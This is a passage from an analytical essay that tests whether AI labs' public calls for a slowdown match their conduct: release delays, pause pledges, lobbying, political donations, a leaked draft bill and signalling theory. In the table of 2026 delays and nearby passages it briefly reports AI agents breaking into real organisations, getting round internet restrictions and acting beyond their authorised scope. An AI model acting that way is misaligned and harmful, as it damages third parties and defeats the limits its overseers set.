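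Acts that make an agreement more likely are a better test. Governments can't enforce a joint slowdown unless they can check that others are complying, and Fortune (2026) explained that the tools the labs' employees asked for in July would be used for this. Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Countries would limit the computing power used to train AI and track chips to verify compliance. The paper acknowledges that nobody will adopt the treaty immediately, so it includes a plan for reaching it in stages.

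Chip tracking can show where the computing power is, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that this requires no futuristic technology, because the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a similar proposal from a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under that proposal, companies would be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

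A lab that wants an agreement could pay for outside research on these methods, but the amount would matter. $100 million is about half a day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so a company could easily afford a grant of that size to look responsible. It would be more convincing if the lab also let the researchers test their methods on its own data centres and publish any failures.

Accepting inspection would be riskier for a lab, since inspectors could find things it would rather hide. If both countries accepted inspection, a sincere lab would also benefit, because it could slow down without relying on a Chinese rival's word. Anthropic has made a start by letting evaluators in, but The New Indian Express notes that the company invites and contracts them and keeps a narrow power to redact, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator. A stronger test would be whether a lab accepts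 inspectors chosen by an international body. American companies might need their government's permission for this, so a refusal would not prove bad faith. They could still say publicly what access they would grant if the government allowed it.

Endorsing Burnham's principle or a ban on AI-made biological weapons is a weaker test. These may be good policies, but a frontier lab would give up almost nothing by supporting them. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS that "even the Chinese" don't want bioterrorism.

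Amodei's position can also be tested without waiting for China. If American companies can safely slow down by as much as their lead over China, China's refusal to slow down doesn't justify doing nothing. He could publish Anthropic's estimate of the lead and say how much of it the company is willing to use. Anthropic could still reply that it would lose ground to OpenAI or Google, but an agreement with China would not solve that problem, because both are American competitors.

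## How the companies' conduct compares with their statements

Readers can compare a lab's statements with what it has done so far, though nobody can yet check what it would do if China agreed to slow down. Starting from a dated statement, they can list what the company did over the following year under three headings: releases and training, written commitments, and lobbying and political spending. For each act, they can also note what the company gave up by doing it.

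The one-year window is only a guide. OpenAI's letter opposing a California safety bill came 15 months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, but it should still count. Less than three months have passed since the calls of September 2026, so any comparison for them is provisional.

To judge how much a company gave up for safety, we have to guess what it would have done otherwise, and AI companies often miss their own deadlines. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Amodei had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024 but later said only that it would arrive "at some point". He did not say the delay was for safety, but if he had, people might now count it among Anthropic's sacrifices.

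### Releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave this reason on the day it announced the model, so the staged release counts as a unilateral delay (grade 5). OpenAI gave up little by delaying, because it had nothing to sell in 2019 and got a great deal of publicity. Critics accused it of hype at the time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from TechTrenches, treats GPT-2 as the start of a pattern that the labs have repeated ever since, and points out that Amodei led the research team behind the model. The facts fit both a desire for publicity and sincere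 worry. The delay applied only to publication, and OpenAI kept working on larger models and announced GPT-3 in May 2020.

The story about Claude in 2022 is harder to date. Anthropic reported in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude the previous spring and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now releasing Claude because other companies' public models had nearly caught up. So the earliest public explanation came about a year after the decision and three months after ChatGPT. Unless someone finds an earlier record of the reason, the entry for 2022 should stay provisional.

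Other explanations fit too. Anthropic was a year old and had little computing power to spare for customers. Vox reported that the first Claude was open only to users Anthropic had approved, and the public had to wait for Claude 2 in July 2023. By then ChatGPT had been out for seven months, so a wish to avoid starting a race can't explain the whole wait. The decision turned out to be very expensive, because OpenAI took the market Anthropic might have had. But hardly anyone, even at OpenAI, expected a chatbot to be so popular, so Anthropic can't have known how much it was giving up.

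OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it on 14 March 2023, and spent the time in between making the model safer. Some of that work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, also makes it a better product. Microsoft had been running GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot for five weeks before the official release, which makes the wait look shorter.

In its document on GPT-4's risks, OpenAI said it had asked forecasters what would keep the release from speeding up the race among labs. They predicted that waiting another six months would help. OpenAI released the model anyway, less than three weeks after Altman wrote that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

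Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known case from 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had the models in February, gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

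Four months between having a model and selling it isn't unusual. GPT-4 took seven, and Amodei's dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply two to five. But Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it to about 50 partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so it was evidently good enough to use by then. The two months from April to June are therefore better evidence of a sacrifice than the whole four. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked that April whether the talk of danger was marketing or a cover for having too little computing power to serve everyone, and outsiders can't easily rule out either.

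Holding back a release also does not slow the development of the next model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that it can even do harm, because a large gap between the models inside a lab and those outside makes it harder for society to see what is coming and react. Holding back Mythos counts as a delay of release, and Anthropic could keep using the model internally. Anthropic also shouldn't get credit for suspending its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, because the US government forced it to.

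Amodei gave the Mythos dates on X in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The reply listed nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz summarizes both men's lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's includes strict filters on biology questions, a clash with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions lost Anthropic customers, but only the Mythos decision delayed a model. Calvin's list includes an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, which both help Anthropic go faster. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

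### Promises to pause

Anthropic made its strongest written promise in September 2023, in the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set precautions for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models exceeded its ability to take those precautions. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

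This was a conditional slowdown position (grade 3), and an unusually good one, because the condition did not depend on what ordinary competitors did. As far as the public knows, the condition never forced Anthropic to pause. When Anthropic first applied the third safety level, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had the precautions ready and released the model the same day.

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would now publish safety goals and regular risk reports, but would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In 2023, it had hoped that other labs would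 copy its policy and governments would turn it into law. Other labs wrote similar policies, but Congress passed no such law.

Anthropic ended its main promise in February 2026, but it had raised the idea of loosening its commitments 16 months earlier. In a footnote to the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

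Critics focused on the timing. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pledge the company's last binding commitment and says that Anthropic afterward raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building. The Next Web placed the weakening of the pledge and the call for a coordinated slowdown within the same six months.

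Anthropic's reason is serious, but it applied in 2023 too. OpenAI was ahead then and had made no such promise, so a pause by Anthropic would also have left the race to others. The bigger difference in 2026 was that models were closer to the point where the promise might require a pause. That doesn't prove bad faith, since people often think hardest about a promise when they may soon have to keep it, but Anthropic did give up the commitment only as it became harder to keep.

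Other labs have their own clauses about competitors.

| Company and document | When it would hold back | Allowance for others' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release when safeguards fall behind | Extreme emergencies only |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Delay if it leads the race and sees a serious risk of catastrophe | No commitment to pause without a significant lead |
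| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has set suitable safeguards | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case | May follow its own rules only if other developers adopt similar ones |
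| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Stop development at the "critical" level | Level applies only if the model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible |

OpenAI's clause requires it to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is looser because it can apply to the whole framework. Meta's definition doesn't mention competitors, but if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own no longer "uniquely" made anything possible.

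Under these clauses, one careless lab could lead several others to loosen their rules. A company that wants to continue can also do so without breaking its promises, because it can usually find a competitor whose safeguards look worse than its own. OpenAI would at least have to say publicly that it was doing this.

### Lobbying

In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for changes to the EU's AI Act. TIME had obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information rules. The act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. In a paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses.

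The two positions are consistent in principle, since his licensing proposal was aimed at much stronger systems. But the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling.

All five companies then faced an actual bill, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that stopped the state from suing before any harm occurred, and then wrote to the governor that the revised bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk said that California should probably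 pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Musk's support for the bill deserves more weight than his one-line reply to Amodei in 2026, since the bill would have applied to xAI. Anthropic's record on the bill is mixed. It helped weaken the bill, then gave the weakened version lukewarm support when its largest competitors were asking for a veto.

SB 53, the milder law that followed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. Amodei counts Anthropic's part in SB 53 among the decisions that hurt the company, but the law mostly required things Anthropic was already doing. The harm was probably political, because the Trump administration disliked state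 AI laws and David Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules.

### Political money

Anthropic and OpenAI's Greg Brockman have also funded opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Trump. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants a single national policy in place of state AI laws and chose as its first target Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. These were personal donations, so OpenAI can say they don't represent its views. Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups to influence state elections.

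$20 million was less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic at the time, so the amount is less informative than which side the company funded. Brockman's donations are in tension with the essay he signed in November 2026 asking for limits on superintelligence, because they helped fund a campaign against one of the few politicians who had got a frontier safety bill through a legislature. He might reply that such limits should be national, and Leading the Future does say it wants national rules.

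Anthropic's lobbying grew quickly too. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year promoting policies that favour data centres, which AI companies need to grow.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

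The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted from that lobbying is a draft law it never meant to publish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft, after Politico obtained a copy. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a judge agreed and there was an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

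In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with this only if it was strong, and few safety advocates thought it was. The draft also contained nothing to slow AI down, although Amodei had called for a slowdown a month earlier.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to legislate them. He also promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. Cimino's reply explains fairly well why the bill sets no limit on the pace of AI development, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic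 offered to give up state laws for so little.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* criticizes the bill but also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. Bullock found it weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, mainly because Anthropic's bill gave officials less power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He noted that a president with a grudge against one AI company could easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its best models in June. That worry would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not the limits on California.

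Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor that states can build on. TechTrenches considers the private draft a better guide than the public essay to what Anthropic wants from Congress. That is reasonable for October, but critics objected loudly between the leak and the essay, and Anthropic may have changed its position in response. The essay names no sponsor and includes no bill text, so the next draft Anthropic shows to congressional staff will be a better test than either document.

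### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work in 2026. In the table, "training by trial and reward" means reinforcement learning, which labs use to improve a model after its initial training (pretraining).

| Announced or reported | Company and delay | Did it follow an incident? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks without some training by trial and reward; its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Yes, the Hugging Face attack; also concern about Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI |
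| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations halted; riskier training environments paused for several weeks | Yes, Claude models had broken into real organisations | Anthropic |
| Late September | OpenAI: a pause on other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Yes, an agent had got round internet restrictions | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No outside incident; poor results in internal safety tests | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Reuters |
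| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model moved from November to January | No | Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic: 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones | No | Anthropic |

The companies reported nearly all of this themselves. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they can't easily confirm which training runs OpenAI stopped or how long it would otherwise have continued them.

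A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of a wish to slow down, because almost any company would stop a system that had just broken into someone else's property. It does show that the labs can stop when they choose to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing and that companies had to use the extra time to install serious controls.

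OpenAI's most interesting case is GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company shelved the planned release even though no attack on outsiders had forced it to. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That is a safety problem, but also a commercial one, since businesses would have complained about an agent that did things they hadn't asked for.

No incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, according to WPXI. Amodei said the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied with safety progress by January. He wanted the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after dozens of earlier transfers, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Some of this would be good business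 anyway, because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets and their theft would hurt its shareholders as well as the public.

TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes Anthropic changed its schedule, because the 26 October prospectus disclosed a delay "for more than a month" in pretraining a new base model, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

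The prospectus and the November essay describe the same stage of training, the same concern about theft and a similar length of time, so they probably refer to the same decision, though neither document confirms this. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay at least three weeks before its shares began trading. In that case, it announced as news something it had already told investors, but it didn't invent the delay for the essay. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by letting the outside evaluators who now work there publish the date training starts.

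Customers won't notice the delay for a while, because a model whose pretraining starts in January is months from release. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. VandeHei and Allen note that Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. That could hurt sales sooner, but outsiders can't tell by how much without a list of models and dates.

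The 14-day wait is the smallest of these measures. It exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Nobody has promised to log or check what the new model does during the wait. It is a fair example of why, as Amodei wrote in the same essay, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What a six-week delay costs

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's own figures for a rough check of that claim, with revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, an increase of 47%.

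The estimate needs four assumptions:

- without the delay, revenue would keep growing by 47% a quarter;
- all of that growth comes from new models, so delaying a model by six weeks stops growth for six weeks;
- growth then resumes at the old rate, and Anthropic never catches up;
- existing customers stay.

At 47% growth per 13-week quarter, revenue grows by a factor of 1.47^(6/13), or about 1.19, in six weeks. A company that stays six weeks behind its original path therefore earns about 16% less than it would have (1 − 1/1.19). At the assumed growth rate, revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 would be about $24.9 billion, and 16% of that is roughly **$4 billion a quarter**. The loss would come later, once the delayed model would have been on sale, and its size in dollars would depend on how large Anthropic was by then.

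This is an upper bound on the growth Anthropic would postpone, and the true figure is probably well below it. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* shows that quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% to 47%. At 20% growth a quarter, the same delay would cost about 8% of revenue instead of 16%. Some new customers would also have come for the existing models anyway, and Anthropic may make up some of the time in later stages of training.

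Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The essay can't be credited with the whole rise, because the shares had slid the week before, and TechTrenches notes that funds tracking a major stock index had to buy them that day.

The fourth assumption is the most likely to fail, and if it does, the loss could exceed the bound. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival. A six-week delay uses up half that lead, and customers have no better model to switch to. If Anthropic is only one month ahead, the rival overtakes it during the delay and can take revenue that Anthropic already has.

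If OpenAI and Google delay by the same six weeks, that danger mostly disappears, so a joint delay hurts a company less than a unilateral one. It hurts the leader least. Futurism made this point in June, when Anthropic was widely thought to have the best models, arguing that stopping the industry then would have cemented Anthropic's dominance. A lab in fourth or fifth place would be agreeing to stay there. Even the leader would have to keep paying for its data centres while it waited.

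## Telling sincere positions from strategic ones

A joint slowdown would cost the leading lab less than its rivals, so the head of that lab could profit from one and still want it for honest reasons. Arguments about the labs' motives usually merge three questions:

- Does the speaker believe that AI is dangerous?
- Does the speaker want development to slow down?
- Would a slowdown also be good for the speaker's company?

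A lab can sincerely support a policy that also benefits it. A manufacturer of fire doors who campaigns for stricter building codes may be afraid of fires, want the codes, and expect to sell more doors. Showing that the campaign is profitable wouldn't prove that the fear is fake. Whether the codes are good is a separate question, since people with real fears can support bad policies. Alberto reasons this way about Amodei, whom he considers "mostly honest". Amodei has investors to satisfy, but he can care about other things too.

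### Six explanations

The lab leaders say they take these positions because they are alarmed. In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

David Sacks offers the most developed rival explanation, regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces his view to a podcast in May 2025. He granted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but said that Anthropic was exaggerating it and that people should ask why. That October he accused the company of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was comparing its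 plans for testing models to the DMV, where American drivers queue for licences.

Sacks's reply to Amodei's November essay was more specific. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and he argued that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article, reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to start at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. The article puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Sacks concluded that Anthropic wanted the rules to cover as many small companies as possible.

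Researchers can check this claim. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so if Sacks is right about the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the lobbyists were asking for something much broader. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Amodei has said that the models of 2023 were too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks. Amodei could answer that developers now get far more out of the same amount of computing. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. Even so, it would be hard to call a threshold that low a rule for the frontier.

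Vice President JD Vance made a vaguer accusation on 14 September, when he said the labs' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he did not name any companies or explain what they hoped to gain, so the accusation can't be tested. Later that week he came closer to accusing the labs of shifting blame to government, complaining that they had built Frankenstein's monster and now wanted a world government to deal with it. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) quotes his advice: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

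The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* explains blame-shifting with the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement that leaves nobody to hold responsible. It argues that the more people discuss what a superintelligent AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are doing now. It also argues that alarm works as advertising, because a technology that could end the world inspires awe, and awe attracts funding.

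Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thinks the labs are afraid of competition. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each lab has to keep spending on better models to retain them. The labs could agree not to compete, but that would break antitrust law and leave the market open to free Chinese models, which he says are only four months behind. A public fear of superintelligence might persuade the government to permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. Others point to timing. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown would give some companies longer to raise profits before a stock-market listing, and OhmyNews notes that Amodei's second essay followed the release of Google's Gemini 4, which some people rated above Claude.

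A lab leader may also want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz disagrees about this with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, though both fear AI. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants careful people to be among those building AI, so he opposes telling them to stop even if their rivals don't. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. People as worried as Alexander hold his view, so a lab leader's refusal to stop alone doesn't prove that the leader is unafraid.

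| Explanation | What it leads us to expect | A fact that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Private words match public ones; requests continue when they hurt the company | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| Regulatory capture | Rules with high fixed costs that reach small firms | Amodei's published outline exempts companies far from the frontier |
| Advertising by alarm | Companies encourage everyone on staff to sound the alarm | Labs discourage staff from discussing the danger, according to Mowshowitz |
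| Protecting a lead before a listing | Leaders ask to slow down and followers refuse; the requests stop after the listing | Musk and Hassabis expressed support from behind; Amodei asked again after listing |
| Shifting blame | Labs ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting rules | Amodei wants existing liability to stay |
| Slowing only if rivals do | Support for joint limits, few sacrifices alone | Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for others |

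None of these facts is decisive. Musk, for instance, may have agreed because a slowdown would help xAI catch up.

The accusers have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been promoting the story that safety concerns are a paid "psyop". If a financial stake were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit many people on both sides.

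### Scott Alexander's case against a plot

In October 2026 Alexander called the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false" and gave three arguments: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the lab leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the views of outside experts, Astral Codex Ten cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who won the Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the risks of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. The blog also lists people who left the labs to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company,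 although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

All this makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear. It is weaker evidence of what their executives believe, because an executive could exploit a fear that others sincerely hold. Some of the experts are also less independent than they seem. Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he resigned in 2023. *What just happened?*, an essay about the AI safety community, criticises its members for rarely challenging the AI companies until recently.

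A person can fear AI without wanting to slow it down. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about both in a survey published in January 2024. The respondents broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

The same gap weakens Alexander's second argument. The early statements by Altman, Musk and Amodei are good evidence that they feared AI before they had anything to sell, but not that they wanted to slow it down.

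Concern may also have influenced who founded a lab. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason both to fear it and to spend a career racing to build it than someone who expects it to be modestly useful. So we should expect many founders to have been worried early on, whatever they thought about slowing down. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained in 2023 that the front-runners in the race were "all AI Safety companies".

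Yudkowsky and Amodei both feared AI in 2013, but Yudkowsky later campaigned against building it and Amodei came to run a lab. The people who found labs are those whose fear did not stop them, so founding one is modest evidence that the founders did not want a general slowdown at the time, or thought that nobody could bring one about.

Alexander's third argument is clearly strong. Few companies try to win customers by saying that their product might kill them, and a lab that invites regulation can't be sure of getting the rules it wants. In June, for example, the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models. But the argument works best against the claim that the labs had a secret plan, and many critics don't rely on that claim. In Doctorow's account, each company only has to notice that a slowdown would relieve it of an expensive race. The warnings evidently didn't scare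 off investors either, since Anthropic raised $81 billion ten weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Mowshowitz offers Alexander some support in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He writes that current employees rarely talk publicly about the danger because the labs, especially Anthropic, discourage it, and that the most worried employees often resign in order to speak. This counts against the crudest version of the advertising theory, since a company that used fear as marketing would presumably want its employees to talk. But companies usually like to control their own advertising, and an executive's warning comes with a plan in which the company survives. The discouragement is also not uniform, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' letter in July.

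The strongest answer to Alexander accepts that the speakers are sincere. The Contrarian grants there are plenty of true believers, but argues that their view became standard in the industry partly because it suited the companies. Investors fund founders whose beliefs require building very large models, those founders hire people who agree with them, and reporters then quote the people who work at the labs. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the related argument that the technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could comprehend, so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

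Evidence that Amodei was worried in 2013 doesn't answer this argument, which is about why people with his beliefs came to run the industry. The argument can explain why worried people run the labs, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or explain why they asked for a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2023.

### Karpf's objection

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a different objection a month before Alexander's post. He believes Amodei means what he says, though he doesn't think the same of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's sincerity doesn't give the AI industry the right to design its own regulation.

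Karpf takes as an example the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because a government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would work beside entry-level employees earning around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

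Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece from a conservative site, goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would do the evaluating. The shared funders and friendships it describes don't amount to control, but they are a reason to ask for independent evaluators.

Karpf's main argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, since even a sincere executive can misjudge how much caution is enough, especially when caution is expensive. Karpf does conclude that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying would have been strong evidence of concern, but going ahead is weaker evidence against it, because someone who sincerely believed that a careful lab had to stay at the frontier would also want the money from going public.

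Karpf (2026) writes in his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong, because a joint slowdown could serve both for a while. But outsiders would still need some way to enforce the slowdown when the two diverged.

### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. Their model fits a lab that advises a government.

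Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the lab knows the number. The government wants the strictness of its rules to equal that number. The lab profits from strict rules, so it always wants them 0.1 stricter.

If the government believed whatever number it heard, the lab would add 0.1 every time, and the government would learn to ignore exact numbers. The lab can still credibly send a rough message. In the most informative outcome, the lab says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government then sets strictness to the average danger in that range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both settings, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

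A lab that benefits from strict rules will therefore say "high" 70% of the time, so the government learns fairly little from its warning. It would learn much more if the lab said "low". The reverse holds for a lab that profits from weak rules. If each company gains what its critics say it gains, Meta's reassurances would deserve skepticism for the same reason as Anthropic's alarm. In this version of the model, the government can learn nothing from a lab's words once the lab's preferred strictness differs from its own by 0.25 or more.

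Whether a company would profit from a slowdown affects how much we can learn about the danger from its statements. A lab leader who asks for a rule that would clearly hurt the lab is more believable, even if making the request does the lab no harm.

### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act or commitment that would be burdensome for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence explained the principle in a 1973 paper on job markets. A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it too hard to be worth getting. A burdensome act is uninformative if everyone would find it equally worthwhile.

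A six-week delay costs a lab the same revenue whether or not its leader is sincere. A sincere leader can accept the loss more easily because they value the extra safety. But an insincere leader might accept it too if the delay also brings good publicity or protects a valuable model from theft.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. It describes four ways of making a signal costly:

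- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender has already paid, such as the money a lab has spent on testing facilities.
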